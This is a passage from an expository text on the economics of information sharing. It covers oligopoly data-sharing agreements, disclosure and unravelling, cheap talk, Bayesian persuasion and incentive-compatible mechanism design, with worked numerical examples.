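The second effect has an exception. Jin (2000), in *A Comment on "A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly"*, corrected an error of Raith's and proved that firms that compete on price should always conceal their costs. Suppose each firm sells 60 minus its own price plus half its rival's, with the same two possible costs as before. If both keep their costs secret, each sets a price of 54 or 66 and expects a profit of 936. A firm that discloses its cost alone expects about 931.4, because its rival responds to news of a low cost by cutting its own price, which takes away the firm's customers when they are most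 profitable. If both disclose, each expects about 933.9, less than the 936 from secrecy, so they wouldn't agree to share either.

Currarini and Feri's survey still says that disclosure is best in this case. Its profit formula omits the cost of serving the extra customers a firm gains when its rival charges more. The rival raises its price when the firm discloses a high cost, but that high cost also makes the extra customers worth less to the firm.

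In Raith's model with uncertain demand, whether pooling signals raises profits depends on how different the firms' products are. Let μ be the effect of a rival's output on a firm's price divided by the effect of its own output, so that μ = 1 for identical products. (If costs rise with output, they count as part of the effect of a firm's own output.) With n firms, pooling among all of them raises profits if μ is below 2/(n + 1) and lowers them if μ is above 2/(√n + 1). Between these values, the effect depends on the signals. For two firms, the thresholds are about 0.67 and 0.83. With μ = 0.75, pooling raises profits only if t is below about 0.39, because firms with noisy signals have more to learn from each other. For nine firms, the thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.5, so products must differ more for an industry-wide agreement to raise profits.

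### Agreements between two firms

An agreement can cover only part of an industry. *Bilateral Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Currarini and Feri, 2007) lets any two firms exchange signals without telling the others. The exchange improves both firms' estimates of demand and helps them predict what the other firms have seen and will do. This second benefit grows with the number of firms left out, and the two firms get it without revealing anything to them.

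Suppose four firms sell identical products. Mean demand is 90 and the variance is 225, as before, but signals are more accurate, with t = 0.8. If nobody shares, each firm expects a profit of about 333.30. If two firms exchange signals, each of them expects about 333.33 and each outsider about 332.71. The pair gains very little, but the outsiders lose about twenty times as much because their rivals now respond to demand more accurately. With t = 0.7, the exchange would lower the pair's profits too.

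Currarini and Feri call a set of agreements pairwise stable if no firm wants to cancel one of its agreements and no two firms want to add one. With many firms and closely related signals, having no agreements is not stable, even if the products are identical. With three or more firms, agreements between every pair are always stable, although all the firms might earn more if nobody shared. This definition covers only one cancellation at a time, and in some cases a firm would gain by cancelling all its agreements at once.

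A stable group can also exclude a player. In one example with four firms, three exchange signals and the fourth would like to join. The three refuse because they can already predict the fourth firm's signal well enough from their own.

### Consumers and the suspicion of collusion

In the original duopoly, consumers' surplus, which is the value they get from the product minus what they pay, equals half the square of total output. Consumers therefore benefit when output varies more and its average stays the same. Pooling has this effect because both firms expand together when demand seems strong. But the firms might also use the pooled information to agree on the output that maximises their joint profit.

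| | Each firm's profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy and competition | 918.0 | 1,827.0 | 3,663.0 |
| Pooling and competition | 916.7 | 1,833.3 | 3,666.7 |
| Pooling and collusion | 1,031.3 | 1,031.3 | 3,093.8 |

Clarke found that the same ranking holds in general. Society does best when firms pool their signals and still compete, and worst when they pool and collude. Pooling makes collusion easier because a cartel struggles to agree on output if some members think demand is falling while others think it is rising. Clarke concluded that authorities could encourage sharing and police collusion more strictly, or ban sharing as a second-best policy.

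Clarke also argued that firms that pool information without compensation must be colluding, because they would otherwise lose by sharing. This inference is reasonable for firms that sell identical products, set quantities and are unsure only of demand. But firms with private costs or sufficiently different products can gain from sharing while they continue to compete. An authority therefore needs to know what the data are about and how the firms compete before it treats a trade association's data exchange as evidence of a cartel. In their survey, Currarini and Feri report little evidence from real markets, partly because sharing is often illegal and so hard to observe. They suggest laboratory experiments instead.

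Sharing doesn't always help society, even when firms compete. Vives found that better information raises total surplus when firms set quantities but lowers it when they set prices, although the firms gain in both cases.

### Platforms that collect and return signals

Some recent work replaces the trade association with a digital platform. Liu and Rahimian (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition*, study a platform that adds random noise to firms' signals before pooling them. In a duopoly, adding noise isn't enough to get the firms to join, because it makes the information they receive less useful as well as the information they give away. But the platform can get them to join if it has its own signal about demand and shows it only to members.

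In the duopoly with t = 1/2, firms are willing to join even if the noise variance of the platform's signal is about five times that of their own. At exactly five times, a firm whose rival joins expects to earn about 917.2 if it also joins and about 917.1 if it stays out. Each firm would earn 918 if the platform didn't exist, but neither wants to be the only one without access. If the platform's signal is too poor to attract firms by itself, adding enough noise to their reports can make them willing to join. The noise also makes the pooled estimate less accurate, so Liu and Rahimian's platform adds as little as it needs. Even then, total surplus can be lower than if nobody shared.

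With three or more firms, the fear of exclusion can be enough to sustain sharing without an outside signal. Suppose three firms face the same demand as in the duopoly and t = 0.8. If all three share, each expects a profit of about 519.2. A firm that leaves while the other two keep sharing expects about 519.1, so no firm wants to leave, although each would expect about 520.1 if none shared. This doesn't contradict Li's result, because in Li's model a firm that reveals nothing still sees what the others reveal. For three firms, full sharing is an equilibrium if the noise variance is below about 0.47 times the variance of demand. This limit rises with the number of firms, because a firm that leaves gives up more information.

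In the model by Çelik and colleagues, demand occasionally jumps, and each firm has some chance of detecting the jump. There are no false alarms, and costs rise with output. For two identical firms, joining always pays if costs rise steeply enough, and the cutoff corresponds to μ = 0.83, Raith's upper threshold. Joining also pays if the firms are very likely to detect jumps or if jumps are common enough. If the firms differ only in cost, the high-cost firm is more reluctant to join, because its rival can expand more cheaply on good news. If they differ only in their ability to detect jumps, the better-informed firm is more reluctant. In simulations of three firms, one better informed than the others, the better-informed firm never joined when all three competed in every market, but it sometimes joined when their markets overlapped less.

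### Sharing training data

Competitors can also share data that improve their products, such as the records a firm uses to train a recommendation system. Unlike a signal about demand, these data can increase the firms' total earnings. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, assume that a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its precision, the probability that a visiting customer buys. More precise firms attract more visitors. The paper proves that there is always a contract that makes every firm better off than it would be without sharing.

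Suppose a firm with N records has precision N/(N + 100), and one firm has 300 records while another has 100. Their precisions are 0.75 and 0.5, and if visitors divide in proportion to these, the larger firm gets 60 percent of the market. If the firms shared everything, both would have precision 0.8 and half the market, and the larger firm's profit would fall from 0.45 to 0.40. Instead, the smaller firm can hand over all its records and receive about 14 in return. Both precisions then rise by 6.7 percent, so market shares stay the same and both profits rise by 6.7 percent. Under this contract, neither firm can gain by understating how many records it has.

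The result depends on profit rising with precision as well as market share. In *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) count only market share, so one firm can gain only if another loses. They call an exchange stable if no group of firms could all do better by leaving and sharing only with each other, even if the remaining firms pooled all their data. A stable exchange exists if customers always choose the most accurate firm. For instance, if three firms are equally placed, two can share with each other and take half the market each, instead of the third each would get if all three shared.

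If customers respond gradually to differences in accuracy, there may be no stable exchange. A firm can then gain customers from a small improvement, so it may accept a deal in which it gives a lot of data and gets little back. Firms can be tempted to leave any exchange for such a deal. Tang and colleagues show that a stable exchange does exist if the members of each group divide their revenue equally.

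Sharing can also affect how much data firms produce. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) models firms, such as robotics companies, that learn by deploying machines. When demand is elastic or the market is maturing, pooling makes firms buy slightly fewer machines early on, because each relies on what its rivals will learn. When capacity limits the market, pooling increases early purchases, but the firms would no longer share voluntarily.

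## Would a player who has seen her signal reveal it?

A firm that joins a sharing agreement makes one decision for every signal it might later see, while a firm that already has its signal decides only whether to reveal that one. In the duopoly with uncertain demand, a firm would refuse to promise in advance to publish its signal, but would want to publish a low signal once it had seen it. Its rival can work this out, and will suspect a silent firm of having seen a high signal. Under certain assumptions, this suspicion leads every type to reveal what it knows.

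### Which signals a firm wants to show

Suppose the signals are verifiable, so a firm can withhold its signal but can't falsify it. An audited order book is an example. As before, mean demand is 90 and t = 1/2. The first firm decides whether to show its signal s, while its rival keeps its own signal secret. For now, assume the rival infers nothing if the first firm withholds s.

If the firm hides its signal, it produces m/3 + [t/(2 + t)](s − m), as it would under secrecy. If it reveals the signal, the rival also responds to the signal. The firm expects the rival's estimate of demand to equal its own on average, so it expects each of them to produce a third of that estimate, which makes its own output m/3 + (t/3)(s − m). In both cases, the firm's expected profit given its signal is the square of its output.

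| Signal | Profit if shown | Profit if hidden | Rival's expected output if shown | Rival's expected output if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 625 | 576 | 25 | 27 |
| 90 | 900 | 900 | 30 | 30 |
| 120 | 1,225 | 1,296 | 35 | 33 |

A firm that saw 60 gains 49 by showing its signal, because the bad news makes its rival produce less. A firm that saw 120 would lose 71. The loss is larger than the gain because a firm with a high signal sells more, so it loses more when its rival expands and pushes down the price. Averaged over all signals, showing costs the firm 5.5, the difference between the 918 and 912.5 found earlier. Gal-Or's result that firms share nothing concerns this average, because her firms decide before they see their signals, so it doesn't predict what a firm that has just seen 60 will do.

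This is consistent with the proof that the ex-ante and conditional conditions give the same equilibria, because a promise to publish binds all the types at once, like the single instruction to a broker. A promise is also public, so a rival who knows the firm has promised to stay silent learns nothing from its silence, whereas without a promise the rival has to guess why the firm is silent.

### How silence unravels

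To follow the rival's reasoning, suppose it has no signal of its own and the firm's signal is equally likely to be 60, 80, 100 or 120. The firm's estimate of demand is then 75, 85, 95 or 105. If the firm shows its signal, both firms produce a third of the estimate.

If the firm stays silent, the rival must infer the firm's signal from its silence. Let ā be the average estimate among the types that the rival thinks would stay silent. The rival produces ā/3, and a silent firm with estimate a produces a/2 − ā/6. If the firm revealed its signal, it would produce a/3, which is larger exactly when a is below ā. So a type wants to reveal its signal whenever its estimate is below the average for silent types.

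| Estimate | Profit if shown | Silent, rival infers 90 | Silent, rival infers 100 | Silent, rival infers 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 506 | 434 | 400 |
| 85 | 803 | 756 | 667 | 625 |
| 95 | 1,003 | 1,056 | 951 | 900 |
| 105 | 1,225 | 1,406 | 1,284 | 1,225 |

If every type stayed silent, the rival would expect an estimate of 90 on average, and the types with estimates of 75 and 85 would do better to speak. Once they speak, only the types with 95 and 105 are silent, so the rival expects 100 on average. The type with 95 now earns 1,003 by speaking and 951 by staying silent, so it speaks too. That leaves only the type with 105, which earns 1,225 whether or not it speaks, because the rival can infer its estimate from its silence. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

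*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) set out the argument for sellers who know the quality of their goods. In Milgrom's proof, a seller can always prove the truth, so no seller accepts an estimate of quality below the true one. Buyers' estimates must be right on average, so no seller can get an estimate above the true one either. In equilibrium, buyers treat any missing information with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst that the evidence allows.

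Before seeing its signal, the firm would prefer to be unable to show it. Its ex-ante expected profit is about 914 with full disclosure, compared with 931 if it could never show its signal, so it would pay up to 17 for a binding commitment not to disclose. The types with 75 and 85 gain from being able to show their signal, but the types with 95 and 105 lose more.

The ex-ante condition alone doesn't rule out silence. Suppose the rival plans to produce 30 whatever the firm shows it. The firm then gains nothing by revealing its signal, and if it never does, the rival loses no expected profit by following its plan, so these strategies form an ex-ante equilibrium. But a rival that saw proof of a signal of 60 would want to produce 25. Milgrom therefore uses *sequential equilibrium*, which requires a player to respond optimally even to evidence she never expected to see.

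Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, extended the analysis to players who can make certifiable statements before playing a Bayesian game, and gave sufficient conditions for all players to reveal everything. Koessler (2002), in *Strategic Knowledge Sharing in Bayesian Games*, also treats the players' information as a result of what they choose to certify. According to Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, firms that set quantities and have private costs fully disclose those costs under the standard conditions, and would also have promised in advance to do so. With uncertain demand, by contrast, unravelling leads to disclosure that the firms would have preferred to avoid.

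### Where unravelling stops

Unlike the four-signal example, the original duopoly has normally distributed signals, so there is no highest signal. If the rival takes silence to mean that a firm saw 200, a firm that saw 250 prefers to stay silent, and the same problem arises for any other number. Hiding every signal above some level isn't an equilibrium either, because a firm with the lowest of those signals would do better to reveal it. Milgrom notes that no sequential equilibrium exists in his game if some report has no least favourable interpretation. The argument works again if signals have an upper limit.

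Unravelling also requires the rival to be certain that the firm has a signal. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if a firm might have none, and can't prove that it has none, the types with unwelcome news can hide among the uninformed. Suppose the firm in the example has a signal only half the time. An uninformed firm estimates demand at 90. If the types with 95 and 105 also stay silent, the average estimate among silent firms is

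(1/2 × 90 + 1/8 × 95 + 1/8 × 105) / (3/4) = 93.3

This average is below 95, so both silent types are right to hide their signals, and it is above 85, so the other two types reveal theirs. If the firm has a signal 90 percent of the time, the average rises to 100.4 and only the type with 105 hides its signal. In general, the cutoff equals the average estimate among firms that either have no signal or choose to hide one. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) point out in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* that this equation always has exactly one solution.

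The option to hide bad news can distort earlier decisions. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, a manager secretly chooses between a project worth 4 for certain and one that is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0. The manager may later get proof of the result, and cares only about the share price before the result becomes public. If investors expect the safe project, they price the firm at 4 when the manager says nothing. The manager can then choose the risky project, reveal a success if there is proof of it, and stay silent about a failure. So investors can't rely on the manager to choose the safe project, although the risky one is worth only 3 on average. In this kind of model, such distortions can lose a firm almost half of its maximum expected value, but never more than half.

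Doubt can persist no matter how much evidence a player shows. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers a hedge fund that can hide the early part of its trading record but not individual weeks. Investors don't know when trading began, so they always suspect that the fund has cut off some losses. In equilibrium, the fund sometimes includes early losses that it could have left out. If every fund with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think very badly of an empty record. A fund with only slightly more bad weeks than good ones would then do better to show everything.

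Disclosure costs can also keep types silent. Suppose it costs 60 to have the signal audited, and the rival infers an estimate of 100 from silence. The type with 95 would gain only 52 from speaking, so it stays silent, as does the type with 105. The types with 75 and 85 still speak, so the rival's inference is correct. In another equilibrium, only the type with 105 is silent. Ben-Porath and colleagues report that accounting researchers, following Robert Verrecchia's 1983 work, use models with disclosure costs to explain why companies reveal only part of what they know.

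Full disclosure also requires the listener to know whether the speaker wants her estimate to be high or low. Suppose a share is worth 10, 20, 30 or 40 with equal probability. A broker knows the value and is equally likely to want a high or low estimate from an investor, who doesn't know which he wants. If the investor estimates 25 when the broker is silent, a broker who wants a high estimate proves values of 30 and 40, and one who wants a low estimate proves 10 and 20. All four values are then equally likely when the broker is silent, so 25 is the right estimate. The broker is silent half the time, and the investor then learns nothing about the value.

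Even whether a firm gains from revealing what it knows can be hard to work out. In *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, Jansen and Pollak (2015) model two firms that set quantities and each have some chance of learning demand. The two effects of disclosure described earlier conflict, because news of high demand gives the rival a reason to expand but also a reason to hold back, since it now expects the firm to produce a lot. The first effect is usually stronger, so both firms disclose low demand and hide high demand.

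The warning can matter more if demand is usually low and one firm is much better informed than the other. Suppose demand is 80 with probability 0.9 and 180 with probability 0.1. The rival almost always knows demand, the firm almost never does, and neither normally shows its signal. The rival then expects the firm to produce 30, so it produces 75 when demand is 180. If the firm learns that demand is 180 and hides its signal, it can earn at most 2,756, by producing 52.5. If it shows its signal, the rival learns that the firm will produce more than 30, both produce 60, and the firm earns 3,600. When firms set prices, the two effects work in the same direction, and firms show high demand and hide low demand.

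Unravelling also relies on small changes in belief producing small changes in action. Suppose an employer must either hire a worker at a wage of 50 or reject her, and her productivity is equally likely to be 40, 60 or 80. The average is 60, so the employer is willing to hire a worker who proves nothing. A worker with productivity 80 could prove it but has no reason to, since she is hired anyway. In another equilibrium, the employer takes silence to mean a productivity of 40, and workers with productivity 60 or 80 prove it. Ben-Porath and colleagues use a model of this kind to show that an equilibrium with full disclosure need not be the only one.

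Finally, the argument assumes that the rival is sceptical enough of silence. If the rival always read silence as an estimate of 90, the types with 95 and 105 could keep their signals hidden indefinitely. A later section describes the experiments on whether people draw the right conclusion from silence.

### Claims that nobody can check

If the firm can report its signal but not prove it, every type wants to claim the lowest signal. If the rival believed such claims, a firm with an estimate of 105 could claim 75, and the rival would produce 25 instead of 35. The firm would then produce 40 and earn 1,600, compared with 1,225 if it told the truth. All types would make the same claim, so the rival should ignore it and produce 30. The firm's ex-ante expected profit is then 931, so it does better on average when its rival can't check its claims.

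Game theorists call costless claims that nobody can check *cheap talk*. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that it can convey some information if different types want different responses. Suppose an adviser knows a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and wants the listener's guess to be 10 too high. In one equilibrium, the adviser says only whether the number is below or above 30, and the listener guesses 15 or 65 respectively. An adviser who knows the number is exactly 30 wants a guess of 40, which is equally far from both, so advisers with lower numbers prefer to say "below" and those with higher numbers prefer to say "above". In the duopoly, every type wants the same response, which is for the rival to produce as little as possible, so cheap talk can't convey information in this way.

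Ziv (1993), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly: The Truth-Telling Problem*, raised this objection to the literature on sharing agreements, which had assumed that rivals could verify the data. Ziv proved that firms will always send misleading information if they can. According to Goltsman and Pavlov, Ziv argued that the assumption is especially doubtful for costs, because a firm's cost function is part of its internal accounts, which outsiders don't audit.

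Ziv's remedy is to make the claim expensive. Suppose one of the firms with private costs of 18 or 42 can publicly waste money to show that its cost is low. A low-cost firm gains 288 if its rival believes its cost is low rather than high, while a high-cost firm gains only 192. Only a low-cost firm would therefore benefit from wasting slightly more than 192, so the rival can believe the claim. But doing so leaves the low-cost firm with about 1,252, less than the 1,296 it would earn if neither firm could reveal anything.

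The same remedy fails for uncertain demand in the four-signal example, because a firm with a low estimate would pay less to prove it than a firm with a higher estimate would pay to imitate it. A firm with an estimate of 85 would gain 97 by passing for one with 75, while a firm that really has 75 would gain only 81 by not being mistaken for one with 85.

Goltsman and Pavlov show that a trusted intermediary can sometimes make cheap talk about costs informative. In an example with two firms, the price is 300 minus their total output. Each firm has a unit cost of 0 with probability 3/4 or 200 with probability 1/4, and neither can produce more than 90. A low-cost firm always produces 90. A high-cost firm produces 5 if it knows its rival's cost is low, and 33.3 if both firms know that both costs are high.

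If the firms announce their costs directly, a high-cost firm expects a profit of about 297 if it tells the truth and 583 if it claims a low cost, so it lies. Now suppose they report privately to an intermediary, who makes an announcement only if both report high costs. A high-cost firm that lies never hears an announcement, so it doesn't know whether its rival will produce 90 or 5. Its best output is then 15.6, which gives it an expected profit of 244. If it tells the truth, it learns what its rival will do and still expects 297. Low-cost firms have no reason to lie, since their own output never changes and they want their rivals to produce less.

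Competition authorities prefer trade associations to publish totals instead of individual firms' figures, because totals make it harder for a cartel to detect a member that breaks the agreement. Goltsman and Pavlov add that aggregation can make honest reporting possible among firms that aren't colluding. They also show that no fixed number of rounds of direct cheap talk can convey any information if costs are independent, every type produces something, and the rival's output lowers the firm's price at a constant rate.

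### Committing to a rule or choosing afterwards

A player who can commit in advance to a rule for what she reveals has more options than silence or full disclosure. The government in an earlier example could get a firm to invest in some bad states because it had committed to such a rule. Without that commitment, it would always recommend investment, even when it knew the state was bad, and firms would ignore its recommendations. In the literature on *Bayesian persuasion*, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow began in 2011, the sender of information is assumed to be able to commit. Much recent research is about how much of the benefit remains if she can't.

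With verifiable signals, she sometimes loses nothing. In an example from *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026), a seller knows the quality of a product, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A buyer buys the product with an add-on if she expects quality of at least 3/4, the product alone if she expects between 1/2 and 3/4, and nothing otherwise. The seller earns 1 from the bundle and p from the product alone.

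If p is 0, the best rule is to reveal only whether quality is above 1/2. A buyer who learns that it is above 1/2 expects quality of exactly 3/4 and buys the bundle. The seller can follow this rule without committing to it in advance, because a seller with quality above 1/2 already gets the best outcome, and one with lower quality can't prove anything that would make the buyer buy.

If p is 0.6, the best rule sells the product alone when quality is between about 0.17 and 0.83. But a seller whose quality is 0.8 would break this rule, prove the quality and sell the bundle. Without commitment, the best equilibrium sells the product alone only when quality is between 0.25 and 0.75. The seller's ex-ante expected profit falls only slightly, from 0.6125 to about 0.609, while full disclosure would give only 0.4.

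In these examples the seller is tempted to reveal more than the rule allows, but in other settings nobody gains by proving her exact type. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, consider a buyer who can show a monopolist evidence of what a good is worth to her. If she proves her exact value, he charges her that amount. They show that in such settings, under some further conditions, voluntary disclosure can achieve almost any combination of payoffs that commitment can. Suppose the buyer's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 and the good costs nothing to make. Without evidence, the monopolist charges 50 and earns 25 on average, and the buyer gets 12.5. With the right partial disclosures, the good is almost always sold, the monopolist still earns about 25, and the buyer gets nearly 25.

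A sender may also have to decide what to find out. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a sender who privately runs tests and then chooses which results to show. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the receiver adopts it only if she thinks it at least 75 percent likely to be good. A sender who could commit would get a good product adopted every time and a bad one a third of the time.

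Suppose instead that the sender can run one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, and so on, and the receiver doesn't know how many. The sender repeats a test that a good product always passes and a bad one passes 20 percent of the time, and shows one pass if there is any. If the receiver assumed that only one test had been run, a pass would convince her that the product was 83 percent likely to be good. But she allows for hidden failures and lowers this to 75 percent, the lowest probability at which she will adopt. The sender makes up for the lack of commitment by using a stricter test, so a bad product gets at least one pass a third of the time, exactly as under commitment.

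Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, reach a less favourable conclusion about a sender who commits to one public test but may then run others in private. In their example, the receiver takes action 0 if she thinks the good state is less than 1/3 likely, action 3 if she thinks it is more than 2/3 likely, and action 2 in between. The sender's payoff equals the action. If the good state has a prior probability of 1/4, the best public test raises the receiver's belief to 1/3 three quarters of the time and otherwise shows that the state is bad, for an expected payoff of 1.5. But when her belief is 1/3, the sender would like to run another test that reveals the state, and show the result only if it is good. A receiver who suspects this treats the absence of a further result as bad news, so her belief falls below 1/3 and she chooses 0.

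Dai and colleagues show that such suspicion hurts the sender only if the receiver is unsure how many more tests the sender can run. If the receiver knows the limit is three, the sender can run three worthless tests and show all the results, which proves that nothing is left to hide. The two papers agree about Arieli and Stewart's example, because its receiver either knows the product is bad or already takes the sender's favourite action, so further evidence can't help the sender. Where it could help, the answer depends partly on what the receiver may believe after seeing something unexpected. In Arieli and Stewart's main result she may hold any belief, while Dai and colleagues restrict her beliefs more tightly.

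The choice of these beliefs also matters when the sender's types could act together. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) gives an example in which a sender has high or low quality and an irrelevant label, A or B. All four combinations are equally likely. The receiver rewards high quality but penalises any sender whose label he can guess. If all types stay silent, each gets about 0.71. If the high-quality types prove their quality and hide their labels, they get 1 and the others get 0, for an average of 0.5.

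Silence is better ex ante, and it is an equilibrium if the receiver would respond to proof of high quality by assuming that the sender has a particular label, such as A, because revealing her quality would then reduce her payoff to −1. But high-quality senders are equally likely to have either label, and all of them would gain from revealing their quality if the receiver recognised this. Gieczewski and Titova therefore reject the silent equilibrium and predict that high-quality senders will reveal their quality but not their labels.

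## Can players who have seen their signals agree on a rule for pooling them?

People often negotiate when they already have private information, a situation Harsanyi called delayed commitment. They can no longer make the kind of sharing agreement that firms sign before seeing their signals, but they can still agree on a rule that turns reports into decisions. The rule must give every type a reason to report truthfully and a reason to join, and the players may learn something from one another's willingness to sign. In the investment game, informed players can agree on a rule that more than doubles their ex-ante expected utility. Informed traders who only want to bet against each other usually can't agree on anything.

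### A reason to report truthfully

Suppose the players in the investment game have seen their signals and can sign an enforceable contract. Each reports g or b. If both report g, they toss a coin and the winner invests alone, which is worth 3.4. If both report b, nobody invests. If the reports differ, one player invests alone, which is worth 1, and the contract has to specify which player. The table shows what each type expects from three such contracts if the other player is honest.

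| Who invests if the reports differ | g-type, honest | g-type who reports b | b-type, honest | b-type who reports g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player who reported g | 1.4375 | 0 | 0 | −0.6875 |
| The winner of a coin toss | 1.25 | 1.0625 | 0.1875 | −0.25 |
| The player who reported b | 1.0625 | 2.125 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |

The last contract fails because a g-type who reports b gets to invest alone whenever the other player has also seen g, which has probability 5/8 and is worth 3.4 to her.

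To write the condition in general, let μ(d | r₁, t₂) be the probability that the rule selects decision d when she reports r₁ and he truthfully reports t₂. If her type is t₁, her conditional expected utility from reporting r₁ is

U₁(r₁ | t₁) = Σ p₁(θ, t₂ | t₁) × μ(d | r₁, t₂) × u₁(d, θ, t₁, t₂)

where the sum runs over every state, every type of his and every decision. The *incentive constraint* is

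U₁(t₁ | t₁) ≥ U₁(r₁ | t₁) for every type t₁ and every report r₁

This is the Bayesian equilibrium condition with reports in place of actions. A player's false report changes the decision but not her belief, which still depends on the signal she saw. A rule that meets the constraint for every player is *incentive compatible*.

A fine could make the last contract work if someone can later verify what the players saw. A g-type gains 1.0625 by lying, so any larger fine would deter her. Jiménez-Martínez (2006), in *A model of interim information sharing under incomplete information*, studies two players who share information they already have, under an arrangement that makes a liar pay a fixed sum. Larger payments lead to more revelation. But the more one player discloses, the less reason the other has to reveal her own information, so each is tempted to leave disclosure to the other.

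Many institutions don't rely on honest reports. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example of a seller who values an object at either $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at either $20 or $100. The four combinations are equally likely. A mediator asks for both values and, if the buyer's is higher, proposes a price halfway between them. If the buyer is honest, a seller who values the object at $0 and says so sells at $10 or $50, for an average gain of $30. If he claims a value of $80, he sells at $90 half the time, for an average gain of $45, so he lies.

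In one equilibrium, the seller always claims 80 and the buyer tells the truth, so they trade at 90 whenever the buyer's value is 100. The mediator could make this outcome the official rule by having them trade at 90 if the buyer reports 100, whatever the seller reports, and then neither would gain by lying.

The *revelation principle* generalises this. For any equilibrium of any institution, there is an incentive-compatible rule with the same outcome. A mediator who knows the equilibrium strategies can collect honest reports, work out what each type would have said and done under the original institution, and carry out the result. A player who gained by lying to this mediator could also have gained by changing her strategy in the original equilibrium. So we can find the best outcome that any institution could achieve by searching only among incentive-compatible rules.

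### A reason to join

The *participation constraint* requires U₁(t₁ | t₁) to be at least the payoff type t₁ expects without the agreement. In the investment game, a g-type expects 0.625 without the agreement and a b-type expects 0, so both types gain from the coin-toss contract. Since every type would sign, a player's decision to sign gives no information about their type.

Myerson's traders have a harder problem. Call a seller with a value of 0 or a buyer with a value of 100 eager, and the other two types reluctant. Suppose two eager traders always trade at 50, and an eager and a reluctant one trade with probability q at a price that gives the eager one a gain of y. The reluctant trader then gains 20 − y, so y can't exceed 20. An eager trader is honest if

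0.5qy + 0.5(50) ≥ 0.5q(100 − y)

which means that q can be at most 25/(50 − y). The table gives three rules with the highest q their y allows.

| y | q | Eager type expects | Reluctant type expects | Ex-ante average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5/6 | 33.33 | 0 | 16.67 |
| 10 | 5/8 | 28.13 | 3.13 | 15.63 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 25 | 5 | 15 |

Even the first rule misses a profitable trade with probability 1/12, and no equilibrium of any mediation plan does better. The traders must also report separately, because an eager seller who heard that the buyer was eager would claim to be reluctant and expect 5/6 × 80 = 66.67 instead of 50. *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem* (1987) studies rules with public messages, where players must not want to change their own reports even after they learn from the other's.

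In the duopoly, the participation constraint can fail for some types. Suppose the firms' signals are verifiable and they consider pooling them after seeing them. With mean demand of 90 and t = 1/2, a firm's conditional expected profit is:

| Its signal | Both keep their signals secret | Both pool | It refuses, and its rival guesses its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 576 | 629 | 625 |
| 90 | 900 | 904 | 900 |
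| 120 | 1,296 | 1,229 | 1,225 |

A firm that saw a signal of 120 would refuse to pool if its rival learned nothing from the refusal. But if the rival takes a refusal to mean 120, the firm does slightly better by joining, because it then sees the rival's signal too. Refusals can therefore unravel as silence does in disclosure games, but this can lead every type to join only if signals have an upper limit.

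### Efficient rules that informed players would reject

A rule is efficient if no alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six versions of this idea. The versions differ in whether they evaluate players' welfare ex ante, at the interim stage or ex post, and in whether they compare a rule with all alternatives or only with incentive-compatible ones.

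In Myerson's example, a rule that always gave the object to whoever valued it more would be efficient if incentives didn't matter, but it isn't incentive-compatible. Among the rules that are, the one with y = 20 is efficient ex ante. The other two are not, because both traders expect less from them before learning their types. They are interim efficient, though, because no incentive-compatible rule is better for every type.

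Holmstrom and Myerson also give an example of an incentive-efficient rule that the players may unanimously reject. In a similar case, two partners must choose a small, medium or large expansion. One is either cautious or ambitious. The other is either flexible or exposed, meaning a large expansion would ruin him. All four combinations are equally likely, and each partner knows only their own type.

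| Type | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is cautious | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| She is ambitious | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| He is flexible | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| He is exposed | 4 | 2 | −20 |

The total payoff is highest if they choose small when she is cautious, large when she is ambitious and he is flexible, and medium otherwise. But a flexible partner would then claim to be exposed to avoid the large expansion. They can remove this incentive by choosing medium instead of small when she is cautious and he reports that he is exposed. A flexible partner then expects a payoff of 2 whatever he reports, and no incentive-compatible rule gives a higher expected total.

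Now suppose she knows that she is cautious. She expects 2 from the rule and would get 3 from a small expansion, so she proposes to drop the rule and choose small. He can believe that she is cautious, because if she were ambitious she would expect 9 from the rule and get 0 from small. If he is exposed, small gives him 4 instead of 2, and if he is flexible, he gets 4 either way, so neither type has a reason to keep the rule. The rule used the medium expansion only to discourage lies about a large one, and he now knows that a large one won't happen.

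Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule *durable* if it can withstand this kind of rejection, and they prove that efficient durable rules exist. The test is a vote between the rule and an alternative that an outsider proposes, with a change only if everyone agrees. For every alternative, the vote must have an equilibrium in which the players are certain to keep the rule. (They have to vote as if the others might support the change, since otherwise everyone could reject anything simply because everyone else did.)

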